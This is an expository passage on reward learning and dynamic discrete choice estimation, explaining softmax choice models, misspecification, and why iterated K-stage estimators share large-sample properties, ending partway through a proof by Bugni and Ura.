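# Can more iterations of reward learning correct a wrong model of human choice?

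## What is a model of human choice, and when is it misspecified?

Reward learning means inferring what people want from what they choose. Econometricians call it estimating dynamic discrete choice models, and use it mostly to predict how people would respond to a new price, tax or rule. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and use it mostly to give a machine a goal that is hard to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Its examples include a study of how Danes would buy and sell cars under lower car taxes, and a model of route preferences that Google fitted to 110 million trips.

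Reward learning relies on a choice model, a rule that turns a reward function (a numerical score for each action in each situation) into probabilities of choosing each action. For humans, the rule is never exactly right. Many reward learning methods are iterative, and whether running them for longer reduces the damage depends on what kind of error the rule contains and on what "iteration" means.

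*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a simulated walker, Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat on a small street grid. She sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, turns left shortly before reaching it, and eats at a donut shop. Her route is poor whichever place she prefers, because a donut lover would have gone to another branch of the shop nearer her starting point, and a café lover would have kept walking. Suppose a recommendation system has to infer what Alice values from this walk. If its designers assumed that people head for what they like best, apart from random slips, the left turn can only be a slip. If they assumed that people give in to nearby temptations, the walk is evidence that Alice likes the café better, though not by much.

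### The softmax rule

Econometrics and machine learning both set the problem up as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s (a street corner, say) and picks an action a from a finite list. The action brings a reward r(s,a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward t steps later counts β^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. The observer sees states and actions but no rewards. The observer can estimate P(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, from a long enough record. Econometricians call these conditional choice probabilities, and machine-learning researchers call them a policy.

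A person who maximised the discounted sum of rewards exactly would, barring ties, take the same action every time in a given state. Real people in what looks like the same state do different things, and a model without randomness gives such a record a probability of zero. Econometricians put the randomness into private circumstances. Each action has, besides its reward, a shock ε(a) that the person sees and the observer does not: the café is crowded today, or a friend is sitting in the donut shop. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s before the shocks arrive, and

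Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for the value of an action apart from its shock. The person takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent draws from the type I extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)) up to a shift. Its attraction is that the algebra comes out clean, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out step by step. Fix a state and let S be the sum of exp(Q(s,b)) over all actions b. The probability that Q(s,b) + ε(b) lies below x is exp(−exp(Q(s,b)) e^(−x)). Multiplying over the actions gives exp(−S e^(−x)) as the probability that even the largest total lies below x, which is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by log S. For action a to win at the level x, its own total must equal x and all the others must lie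 below. The density of that event is exp(Q(s,a)) e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)), and its integral over x is exp(Q(s,a))/S. Hence

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)).

Economists call this the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. Under this rule, a person choosing between two actions picks the one with the higher Q 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2. Reward is measured in units of the spread of the shocks. As that spread shrinks towards zero, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one.

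If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best action is log S, so V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)). Substituting this into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)).

This equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum. Because β is below 1, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate solutions brings them closer together, so the equation has exactly one solution. A reward function, a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities therefore determine exactly one set of choice probabilities.

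### The same formulas from entropy

Machine-learning researchers derived this rule in a different way. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) starts from averages that summarise a demonstrator's behaviour, such as the average distance walked. Many policies reproduce the same averages, so the method selects the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the most random one given what the demonstrator could know at each step. This choice assumes no more regularity than the data require. Each average to be matched adds a Lagrange multiplier to the optimisation, and these multipliers are the weights of a linear reward function.

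A person who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy would behave in the same way. In a given state s, such a person picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ_a q(a)Q(s,a) − Σ_a q(a) log q(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier η to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), which is the softmax again, and the maximum equals log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)), which is the V(s) of the econometric model. The soft Bellman equation follows. Kang states as a theorem that the two models give the same Q, choice probabilities and distribution over observed sequences when the shocks are centred at zero with their scale set to one and the entropy bonus has a weight of one.

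No record of choices can therefore separate the two accounts, but they explain differently why Alice sometimes picks the donut. On the econometric account, she had a reason that the observer missed, and the choice was right for her. On a literal reading of the entropy account, she enjoys randomness for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust doubt that people do. Few users of the method seem to read it that way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the entropy term as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that it captures sensible caution in people of limited ability, who may take a direct train over a slightly faster route on which one missed connection ruins the plan. These differences don't matter for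 predicting choices in the same setting, but they do matter for judging how well off Alice is, because the entropy term measures a real benefit if her shocks were reasons and no benefit if they were errors.

Boltzmann rationality, another softmax model common in IRL, differs from this one because it applies the softmax to a Q that comes from the ordinary Bellman equation. That Q values each action as though the person will choose optimally at every later step, even though the model assumes they sometimes make mistakes.

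### When the choice model is wrong

The reward function has unknown parameters θ, and estimation means finding the θ whose implied choice probabilities best match the recorded choices. A model is misspecified when no value of θ makes it reproduce the process that generated those choices. Bugni and Ura (2016), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, express this as a distance between the model's choice and transition probabilities at θ and the true ones. The model is misspecified if the smallest distance over all θ is above zero.

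A model of human choice can be misspecified because it uses the wrong discount factor, β, which observers often fix in advance. Suppose Alice's true β is 0.5, and she values the café at 4 and a donut at 1. At k steps from the café, she makes a single decision between a donut now and a walk to the café with no further choices on the way. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds in favour of the café are 4 × 0.5^k − 1, which is 1 at one step, 0 at two and −0.5 at three. An observer who assumes a β of 0.9 and sees only the decisions at one and two steps can fit them perfectly by valuing the café at about 11.1 and a donut at 9. Decisions at three steps reveal the mistake, because the fitted model gives a café probability of 29 per cent when the true probability is 38 per cent. With β fixed at 0.9, no pair of values fits all three distances.

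The observer's assumption about Alice was false, but the model still fit the data from two distances perfectly. This is not misspecification under the econometric definition. Skalse and Abate use the word more broadly, for any case in which the assumed rule from rewards to behaviour differs from the true one, even if some reward function fits the data. Their usage suits anyone who cares about the rewards themselves, because the perfect fit put the café's value only about a quarter above the donut's, when Alice values the café four times as much.

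A model with a constant discount factor β may be wrong about real people whatever value β takes. Much behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward at delay d weighted by something like 1/(1 + d). Evans and colleagues give the standard example, in which a person with such weights takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With a constant β, both choices depend on whether 100 exceeds 110β, so no value of β produces both.

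The reward function can also have the wrong form. In an example from Bugni and Ura, the researcher assumes that the reward from an action is linear in a state variable x, when the true reward also contains an x² term. If x is distance walked, the model leaves out that each additional mile is more tiring than the last.

Another example is a mixed population. Two types of people, A and B, each follow the model exactly but with different parameters, and the researcher pools their choices. If type B makes up a share τ of the population, the pooled choice probabilities are (1 − τ) times those of type A plus τ times those of type B. An average of two softmax rules is not in general a softmax rule with the same form of reward, so the estimate describes neither type.

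People also make systematic mistakes, such as giving in to temptation, which the softmax doesn't capture because it allows only for random error. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still get the person's values wrong. They also built a choice model that allows for false beliefs and temptation, and applied it to three simulated lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts from the two donut shop visits and treated the café visit as noise. A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, which seems about right for three lunches, and it depends on how much random error one assumes beforehand. The researchers also showed people similar walks by a character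 named Alice. Subjects who had already seen her go to the café on earlier occasions rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of her detour. This is evidence that the model's inferences about motives resemble people's, though people's guesses about motives can be wrong too.

### Sampling noise and non-identification

Two other problems can look like misspecification. One is sampling noise, the gap between the choice frequencies in a finite record and the true choice probabilities. More data reduces sampling noise but does not correct a wrong discount factor. If Alice picks the café half the time, 100 independent lunches give an estimate of that probability with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 lunches reduce the error to half a point.

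Non-identification means that several reward functions imply the same behaviour under the assumed model, so the reward stays ambiguous even when the model is right and the data are unlimited. Under the softmax rule, log P(a|s) − log P(b|s) equals Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), so choices identify differences in Q but not its level. In particular, potential-based shaping, which adds β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for any function h of the state, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Rawat and Rust point to an extreme case in which the reward equals log P(a|s). Then V(s) is zero in every state, the future-value term in the soft Bellman equation vanishes, and the reward fits the choices perfectly for any discount factor. Such a reward function may still predict badly what Alice would do on a different street grid.

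A softmax model whose reward can take any form can reproduce any strictly positive choice probabilities, so it is never misspecified in the econometric sense, but it does not determine a unique reward. To get a single answer, econometricians restrict the reward to a formula with few parameters or fix the reward of one action in every state. Either assumption can be false. A false formula will usually worsen the fit, given enough data, but fixing one action's reward at the wrong value makes the estimated rewards wrong without worsening the fit.

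### Three things called iteration

Researchers use the word "iteration" for three different procedures. In the first, an optimiser takes repeated steps towards the best value of one fixed objective. In the algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues, each step solves the soft equations backwards from the last period, computes the average features that the resulting policy would produce, and changes θ in proportion to the difference between the demonstrator's average features and the policy's. The objective is convex, so standard methods of this kind converge to the maximum likelihood estimate. The model and the data determine that estimate before the first step, so further steps can only remove the numerical error left by stopping early.

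Other methods refit θ several times to the same recorded choices, changing the objective between fits. Because solving the whole decision problem for every trial value of θ is slow, these methods start with a guess at the person's future choice probabilities, often the observed frequencies. They fit θ using that guess, compute new choice probabilities from the fitted model, and fit again, for a total of K fits. The policy mapping, Ψ, takes assumed future choice probabilities and a value of θ and returns today's choice probabilities. As K grows, the assumed future probabilities come to agree with the model's own predictions.

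Some systems collect new choices from people after each fit. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), for example, people compare a system's outputs, developers refit the reward model and retrain the system, and people then compare the new outputs. A later round can include situations that were absent from every earlier round. Running more optimiser steps or increasing K cannot add such situations.

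## How do the iterated estimators work, and why does the number of iterations drop out?

Econometricians began refitting θ to the same recorded choices because estimating it directly was slow. John Rust developed the direct method in 1987 to study Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which worn engines to replace. Zurcher had to think ahead because he might have to replace an engine next month if he kept it today. Rust notes in *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* that such decision problems generally have no closed-form solution, so the researcher has to solve them numerically.

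The nested fixed point estimator searches for θ using two loops. The outer loop tries a value of θ, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that value, which gives P(θ), the choice probabilities that the model implies. The outer loop then computes the likelihood of the recorded choices under P(θ) and adjusts θ to increase it. The search ends at the maximum likelihood estimate.

Most of the computation is in the inner loop, which has to run again for every θ that the search tries. One way to run it is to apply the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. Each application multiplies the remaining error by β, so with a β of 0.9999, a usual value for the bus data, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 23,000 applications. Policy iteration takes far fewer steps. It alternates between computing the value of following a fixed set of choice probabilities forever and computing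 the best choice probabilities given those values. But each step requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Rawat and Rust say this work grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states makes each step take about eight times as much computation.

In *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, Aguirregabiria and Mira (1999) needed 59 policy iterations and 955 seconds on a desktop computer of the time to fit Rust's model with 500 mileage levels and two unknown parameters. That model covers only one person, Zurcher. In a study of workers or households, the researcher has to solve the problem separately for each combination of sex, age group, region and so on. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out that researchers respond by leaving variables out, which can make the model badly misspecified.

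### Reading values off the choices

Hotz and Miller (1993) replaced the inner loop with the recorded choices. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds between two options equal the difference in their values, so Alice's choices at a street corner show how much more one direction is worth to her than another, counting all later consequences. They proved that choice probabilities and value differences also determine each other for many other distributions of the shocks.

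To use this for estimating θ, the researcher needs to know what the future is worth for any trial value of θ. Suppose that a person will follow the choice probabilities P in every future period. The value of being in state s is then

V_P(s) = Σ_a P(a|s) [ r(s,a) − log P(a|s) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V_P(s′) ].

The term −log P(a|s) is the average shock to action a when the person chooses it, a result Kang derives from the properties of the Gumbel distribution. Someone who takes an action only 2 per cent of the time does so when its shock is unusually favourable, 3.9 on average. If they take it 98 per cent of the time, the average shock when they do is 0.02, just above the overall mean of zero.

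Given P, the equation is a system of linear equations in V_P, because it contains no maximum and no logarithm of a sum over unknown values. Solving that system once replaces the whole inner loop. This reduces computation most when the reward is a weighted sum of known features with the weights in θ, because V_P is then also linear in θ. The researcher solves one system for each feature and one for the shocks, only once, before the search for θ begins. Estimating θ is then an ordinary logit regression.

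The method's weakness is that it takes P from observed frequencies. Many states appear only a few times in a typical record, so their frequencies are noisy, and errors in P cause errors in V_P and then in θ. Aguirregabiria and Mira warn that the estimates can be very imprecise even in samples that economists would call large.

### Refitting K times

Both ways of estimating θ use the policy mapping Ψ, which finds V_P from the equation above, uses it in place of V to get a value Q for each action, and applies the softmax. The result, Ψ(θ, P), is the best set of choice probabilities today for a person who will behave according to P from tomorrow on. When today's probabilities match the assumed future ones, so that P = Ψ(θ, P), P is the model's solution P(θ). Bugni and Ura note that applying Ψ repeatedly leads to this solution from any starting point.

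Aguirregabiria and Mira's method starts where Hotz and Miller's does and then keeps going:

1. Estimate the starting choice probabilities, P_0, from the recorded frequencies, smoothing across neighbouring states if the data are thin.
2. Hold the assumed future probabilities at P_0 and find the value θ_1 that makes the recorded choices most likely when today's choice probabilities are Ψ(θ, P_0).
3. Update the probabilities by setting P_1 = Ψ(θ_1, P_0).
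4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with P_1 in place of P_0, then with P_2, and so on. The K-th value of θ is the K-stage estimate, θ_K.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002, *Econometrica*) show that K = 1 gives a Hotz–Miller estimator and that Rust's estimator is the limit as K grows. This limit exists only if the iterations converge, in which case the final pair (θ, P) satisfies P = Ψ(θ, P).

"Swapping" in the title refers to the order of the loops. Rust's method searches over θ in the outer loop and solves for choice probabilities in the inner loop. The K-stage method updates the choice probabilities in the outer loop, once per round, and searches over θ in the inner loop, where the search takes little computation. Aguirregabiria and Mira saw little point in solving the decision problem exactly for a value of θ that is still far from the final estimate. On the bus data, their method needed 3 policy iterations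 and 51 seconds, while Rust's needed 59 iterations and 955 seconds. Starting Rust's method from a better guess at θ reduced its iterations to about 34, but it was still roughly eleven times slower. The two methods' estimates agreed to the twelfth significant digit, and this agreement first prompted the paper.

It is surprising that the estimators agree so closely, because the K-stage method holds the assumed future fixed while it searches for θ. Under the model, a different θ would change that future too, so one would expect ignoring this effect to distort the estimate.

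### A two-period example

A two-period problem can be checked by hand. In period 1, a person either stops, for a reward of 0, or continues to period 2, for a reward of −1. In period 2, the person picks A, for a reward of θ, or B, for a reward of 0. Each option's reward also includes a Gumbel shock with mean zero, and future rewards are not discounted.

Let P be the probability of picking A in period 2. The average shock is −log P when the person picks A and −log(1 − P) when they pick B, so the value of reaching period 2 is

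V(P) = Pθ − P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) = Pθ + H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy. The person goes on to period 2 with probability logistic(V(P) − 1), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In period 2 there is no future left to consider, and the person picks A with probability logistic(θ). These two formulas are the whole of Ψ for this problem, and the assumed P affects only the first.

The derivative of V is

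dV/dP = θ − log(P/(1 − P)),

which is the reward difference minus the log-odds of P. It is zero when P = logistic(θ), the probability that the model itself predicts. The second derivative is −1/(P(1 − P)), which is negative, so V has its maximum there. A small mistake about P therefore has almost no effect on V or on the predicted choice in period 1, provided that P was close to the model's solution to begin with. This is the zero-derivative property.

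When θ = 1, the model's solution is P = 0.731, which gives V = 1.313, and 57.8 per cent of people go on to period 2. An observer who plugs in 0.631 instead, a mistake of 10 percentage points, gets V = 1.289 and predicts 57.2 per cent. A mistake of 1 percentage point is a tenth as large but lowers V by 0.00025, about a hundredth as much.

Now suppose that θ is unknown and the observer has a record of 1,000 people, of whom 600 went on to period 2 and 420 of those picked A. The starting estimate P_0 is 420/600, or 0.70. Holding it fixed, the observer looks for the θ that best fits both sets of choices, by solving

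P_0 × (0.6 − logistic(V(P_0) − 1)) + 0.6 × (0.7 − logistic(θ)) = 0.

The first term comes from the period 1 choices and the second from the period 2 choices. The solution is θ_1 = 0.9891. The updated probability is logistic(0.9891) = 0.7289, and fitting again with this value gives θ_2 = 0.9905. Further rounds do not change the first four decimals, and 0.9905 is the maximum likelihood estimate. Together, the iterations after the first moved the estimate by 0.0014, much less than its standard error of about 0.06.

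When P_0 = 0.5, a guess that ignores the data, the estimate is 1.041 after the first round, 0.992 after the second and 0.990 after the third. The distance between the assumed P and its final value falls from 0.23 to 0.01 and then to 0.0002.

### Why the derivative is zero in general

The same argument works with any number of states and periods. Fix θ, and let the assumed probabilities P be the model's solution. Shift a little probability from action b to action a in a single state s. For each unit of probability shifted, the immediate effect on V_P(s) is

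[Q(s,a) − log P(a|s)] − [Q(s,b) − log P(b|s)].

At the model's solution, the log-odds of a against b equal Q(s,a) − Q(s,b), so the two brackets are equal and the effect is zero. The shift could change the value of other states only by changing the value of s, which the person may visit later. It does not change the value of s to first order, so it does not change any other state's value to first order either. Today's choice probabilities depend on the future only through these values, so the derivative of Ψ with respect to P is also zero. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove this for other shock distributions too, provided that the shocks are added to the reward and do not help predict the future once the observed state and action are known.

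By the envelope theorem, someone who is already doing the best they can loses almost nothing by deviating slightly, just as a walker at the top of a hill loses almost no height by taking a small step. The choice probabilities P(θ) are the best plan for a person with reward parameter θ, so a slightly different plan has nearly the same value. Aguirregabiria and Mira write that the best response today to a small deviation tomorrow "is still not to deviate".

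The property also resolves the puzzle about holding the future fixed. Write Ψ_θ and Ψ_P for the derivatives of Ψ with respect to θ and P. Differentiating both sides of P(θ) = Ψ(θ, P(θ)) gives

P′(θ) = Ψ_θ + Ψ_P P′(θ).

The second term is the effect of θ on today's choices through changes in the person's future behaviour. Ψ_P is zero at the solution, so P′(θ) = Ψ_θ. Once the K-stage method has settled, the slope it uses is therefore the true slope of the likelihood, even though it ignores the second term. Its final estimate then satisfies the same conditions as the maximum likelihood estimate. If the likelihood has several peaks, either method can end on the wrong one. The proof rules this out by assuming that only one value of θ satisfies the conditions.

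This property is familiar from Newton's method, which solves f(x) = 0 by repeatedly replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x). The derivative of that expression is f(x)f″(x)/f′(x)², which is zero wherever f(x) is zero. This is why Newton's method roughly squares its error at each step once it is close to the solution. Rawat and Rust note that policy iteration is Newton's method applied to the soft Bellman equation, so we should expect Ψ to have a zero derivative at its solution.

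In statistics, P is a nuisance parameter, meaning something the researcher must estimate to get θ but isn't interested in for its own sake. A method is Neyman orthogonal when small errors in the nuisance parameter have no first-order effect on the equation that determines the parameter of interest. Rawat and Rust describe the K-stage method in these terms. Only the square of the error in P_0 matters, so P_0 can be fairly rough. In *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with Fixed Point Constraint*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008) require the error in P_0 to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1. An error of 0.05 in P_0 then contributes about 0.0025, which is small compared with ordinary sampling error of around 0.01.

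### Why every K has the same large-sample distribution

Suppose that the model is right, and let θ∗ and P∗ be the true parameter and the true choice probabilities. Let g(θ, P) be the average, over the n recorded choices, of the derivative of log Ψ(θ, P) with respect to θ. The K-stage estimate is the value of θ at which g(θ, P_(K−1)) is zero. When both θ_K and P_(K−1) are close to the truth, a first-order expansion gives

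0 ≈ g(θ∗, P∗) − J (θ_K − θ∗) + C (P_(K−1) − P∗),

where −J is the average effect on g of a small change in θ, and C is the average effect of a small change in P. Rearranging and multiplying by √n,

√n (θ_K − θ∗) ≈ J⁻¹ [ √n g(θ∗, P∗) + C √n (P_(K−1) − P∗) ].

The number of iterations appears only in the last term, through P_(K−1). If C is zero, it drops out.

C is the average of the mixed derivative of log Ψ with respect to θ and P. This derivative equals Ψ_θP/Ψ − Ψ_θΨ_P/Ψ², where subscripts denote derivatives. The second term is zero by the zero-derivative property. The average of the first term weights each action by its true probability, which is Ψ because the model is right. This weight cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of Ψ_θP over all actions. Probabilities sum to one for every θ and P, so this sum is also zero, and therefore C = 0.

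In the two-period example, the period 1 choices contribute (e − π)P to g, where e is 1 for a person who goes on and 0 for one who stops, and π is the model's probability of going on. The derivative of this with respect to P is

(e − π) − P π(1 − π) dV/dP.

The second term vanishes because V is flat at the model's solution. Bugni and Ura stress that this zero derivative is a property of the assumed model, whether or not the model describes anyone. The first term averages zero only if people really do go on with probability π, as the model predicts, so an error in the model can enter through that term.

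The remaining term, J⁻¹ √n g(θ∗, P∗), does not contain K. It is approximately normal with mean zero and variance J⁻¹, and since P′(θ) = Ψ_θ at the solution, the maximum likelihood estimate has the same distribution. The argument holds at every round because each update passes the previous estimates through a smooth function. If P_0 approaches the truth at the usual rate, so do P_1, P_2 and later estimates. Researchers normally estimate the transition probabilities beforehand from the same record, and errors in those estimates add the same amount to the variance of θ_K for every K.

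Kasahara and Shimotsu write the variance of the one-stage estimate as the sum of J⁻¹ and a term for the noise in P_0. The second term is proportional to the square of C, so it vanishes when the derivative is zero. In games between several decision-makers, the derivative is generally not zero, because each player's best choice depends on what the others will do, and the noise in P_0 still adds to the variance. In *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, Dearing and Blevins (2019) constructed a different sequence of estimates for these games, whose large-sample distribution is again the same at every iteration.

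When there are very many states, even the linear system for V_P takes a lot of computation to solve, so researchers use an approximate solver and stop it after q steps in each round. This q is easy to confuse with K. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, prove that when the reward is linear in θ, the rounds converge to exactly the same estimate for every q, in any sample. Each round starts from the previous round's approximate solution, so the system is solved by the time the rounds converge. Changing K does change the estimate in any finite sample, as the move from 0.9891 to 0.9905 illustrates, and only the large-sample distribution stays the same.

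The saving matters most when the population contains hidden types, because each round requires a separate solution for each type. Estimating household demand for cola with ten types took Chen and colleagues 4.8 minutes on average.

### What iterating buys in small samples

Two estimators with the same large-sample distribution can behave differently on samples of realistic size. Aguirregabiria and Mira tested this by simulation. They generated 500 artificial data sets for each sample size from Rust's bus model, with 200 mileage levels and a β of 0.9999, and compared maximum likelihood with the estimates after one, two and three rounds. The table gives the average absolute error in the parameter that governs how fast running costs rise with mileage, as a percentage of its true value.

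| Observations | Starting probabilities | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | smoothed frequencies | 23.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| 5,000 | smoothed frequencies | 17.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | smoothed frequencies | 13.5 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | random numbers | 723.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |

The second round removes nearly all of the avoidable error. Later rounds improve the estimates very little, although the process took between five and six rounds on average to converge when it started from smoothed frequencies. The other parameter, the cost of replacing an engine, behaves similarly. With 10,000 observations, its average error is 8.0 per cent after one round and 6.0 per cent after two, and maximum likelihood does no better.

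Aguirregabiria and Mira worried that their model was too easy a test. It has one state variable and two actions, so the frequencies can be very inaccurate only when the sample is small, and then maximum likelihood is inaccurate too. So they replaced the starting probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1 (last row of the table). This makes the one-stage estimate useless, and more data would not correct it, because the theorem holds only if the starting probabilities approach the true ones. The two-stage estimate is nearly as good as before.

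*Pseudo-likelihood estimation and bootstrap inference for structural discrete Markov decision models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2008) derives the rate at which the iterations approach maximum likelihood and uses it to explain these simulations. Let d be the distance between the current choice probabilities and those where the process will settle. After another round, the distance is of order d/√n + d². The d² comes from the curvature of Ψ, as in Newton's method. The d/√n arises because the sample never matches the model's probabilities exactly, so the first of the two terms in the two-period derivative averages to zero only up to sampling noise. If the starting frequencies have an error of order 1/√n, one round reduces the distance to order 1/n and two rounds reduce it to order n^(−3/2). With n = 10,000 observations, these orders are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001.

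Rates of this kind leave out constants, which are evidently large in the bus model. After one round, the average error exceeds that of maximum likelihood by 30 per cent with 2,500 observations, 50 per cent with 5,000 and 52 per cent with 10,000. In theory this excess must eventually shrink to zero as the sample grows, but it shows no sign of doing so in the simulations. Part of the reason is probably the discount factor of 0.9999, which lets a mistake about future choices affect values over thousands of periods. Even with 10,000 observations, the theorem alone is not a good reason to stop at K = 1, at least when the starting probabilities are this rough and another round takes so little computation.

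Aguirregabiria and Mira offer an explanation of why the second round helps so much more than the third. The starting probabilities are frequencies computed without the model, while the updated ones incorporate its assumptions about the distribution of the shocks, the formula for the reward, and how present and future rewards add up. In the two-period example, the starting value of 0.70 uses only the choices of the 600 people who reached period 2. The updated value of 0.729 also uses the period 1 decisions of all 1,000 people, which are informative about θ only if the model is right about why people go on. Later rounds add no new assumptions about the reward or the shocks. They only bring the assumed future closer to the model's own predictions.

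## What does iterating do when the choice model is slightly wrong?

Bugni and Ura (2019) proved that when the model's error is small and the sample is large, the bias in the estimate of θ is the same for every K, to a first approximation. The bias is the average estimate over repeated samples minus the true value. Extra rounds therefore neither reduce the bias nor increase it, so a small error in the model is not a reason to stop at K = 1. This is true even though the recorded frequencies P_0 do not depend on the model, while P_1, P_2 and all later choice probabilities do. If the model is wrong, each round makes the assumed future agree better with the model and perhaps worse with the person.

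### Errors that shrink as the sample grows

A large-sample theorem has trouble with a wrong model. If the model's error stays fixed while the number of observations n grows, sampling noise disappears and only the error is left. Different estimators then usually settle on different values of θ, which may have no clear relation to what the person wants. Local misspecification avoids this by letting the error shrink as n grows. Write Π_n for the true probabilities of every combination of state, action and next state. Bugni and Ura assume that

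Π_n ≈ Π∗ + n^(−δ) B.

The model reproduces Π∗ exactly, with parameter θ∗ and choice probabilities P∗. B gives the direction and size of the model's error, and δ gives the rate at which the error shrinks. δ is positive, but the researcher doesn't know its value. The researcher wants to estimate θ∗.

Bugni and Ura warn that the assumption that the model's error shrinks as the sample grows is only a way to approximate a finite sample and should not be taken literally. Collecting more data about people does not make them conform better to a model. A researcher has only one sample, so δ is best read as describing how large the model's error is compared with the noise in that sample, which is of order 1/√n. At δ = 1/2 the two are of similar size. A larger δ means the error is much smaller than the noise, while a smaller δ means the error is small in absolute terms but larger than the noise. Earlier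 work on local misspecification usually required δ to be at least 1/2.

The assumption concerns only the effect of the error on the data, so it doesn't matter which part of the model is false. Bugni and Ura give three illustrations, each with a number τ that measures the departure from the model. Two were described earlier. In the example with the omitted x² term, τ is the coefficient on x², and in the mixed population, it is the share of type B. In the last illustration, people are slightly irrational. After seeing the shocks, a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp([Q(s,a) + ε(a)]/τ), instead of always taking the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). When τ is small, the person nearly always takes the best action and occasionally takes one that is almost as good. In all three cases, if τ shrinks at the rate n^(−δ), so does the gap between the true choice probabilities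 and the model's.

### A wrong cost in the two-period example

In the two-period example, a person could stop or pay a cost of 1 to go on to period 2, where option A was worth θ and option B was worth nothing. Suppose θ is 1 and the true cost of going on is 0.57, but the observer still assumes it is 1. Then 67.8 per cent of people go on, 10 percentage points more than the observer's model predicts. Their choices in period 2 match the model's predictions.

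Suppose the observer knows both choice probabilities exactly, so there is no sampling noise. Since θ is the only unknown, the observer can explain the extra people in period 2 only by overestimating how attractive A is. The estimate of θ is 1.290 after the first round and 1.295 after the second, and it stays there in later rounds. Iterating adds bias, as the conjecture predicts, but only 0.005 on top of the 0.290 already present after the first round.

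Now suppose the cost is 0.96, so 58.8 per cent of people go on, 1 percentage point more than predicted. To three decimal places, the estimate is 1.030 after any number of rounds. The model's error is ten times smaller than in the previous example. The bias is about ten times smaller too, so it is roughly proportional to the error. The effect of iterating is about a hundred times smaller, down from 0.0045 to 0.00005, so it is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

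These two cases fit the local device with δ = 1/2 if the error in the probability of going on is 1/√n. That error is 10 percentage points at n = 100 and 1 percentage point at n = 10,000. When both are multiplied by √n, the bias is about 3 at either sample size, while the effect of the second round falls from 0.045 to 0.005 and keeps falling as n grows.

### The theorem and its proof

As before, the K-stage estimate solves g(θ, P_(K−1)) = 0, where g is the slope in θ of the average log-likelihood. Let f_n be the researcher's estimate of the transition parameters and f∗ its limit, and let r be the smaller of δ and 1/2. Bugni and Ura prove that for every fixed K,

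n^r (θ_K − θ∗) = J⁻¹ n^r [ g(θ∗, P∗) + D (f_n − f∗) ] + a remainder that tends to zero.

D is the effect on g of a small change in the transition parameters, and −J is still the effect of a small change in θ. K appears only in the remainder. The rest of the right-hand side is normally distributed in the limit, though its mean may no longer be zero.

The proof starts from the same first-order expansion as when the model is right:

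0 ≈ g(θ∗, P∗) − J (θ_K − θ∗) + D (f_n − f∗) + C_n (P_(K−1) − P∗).

K could matter only through the last term. When K = 1, the frequencies P_0 differ from the true choice probabilities by sampling noise of order n^(−1/2), and the true probabilities differ from P∗ by the model's error, of order n^(−δ). The error in P_0 is therefore of order n^(−r). Raw frequencies are computed without the model, but using them as P_0 does not bring P_0 any closer to P∗.

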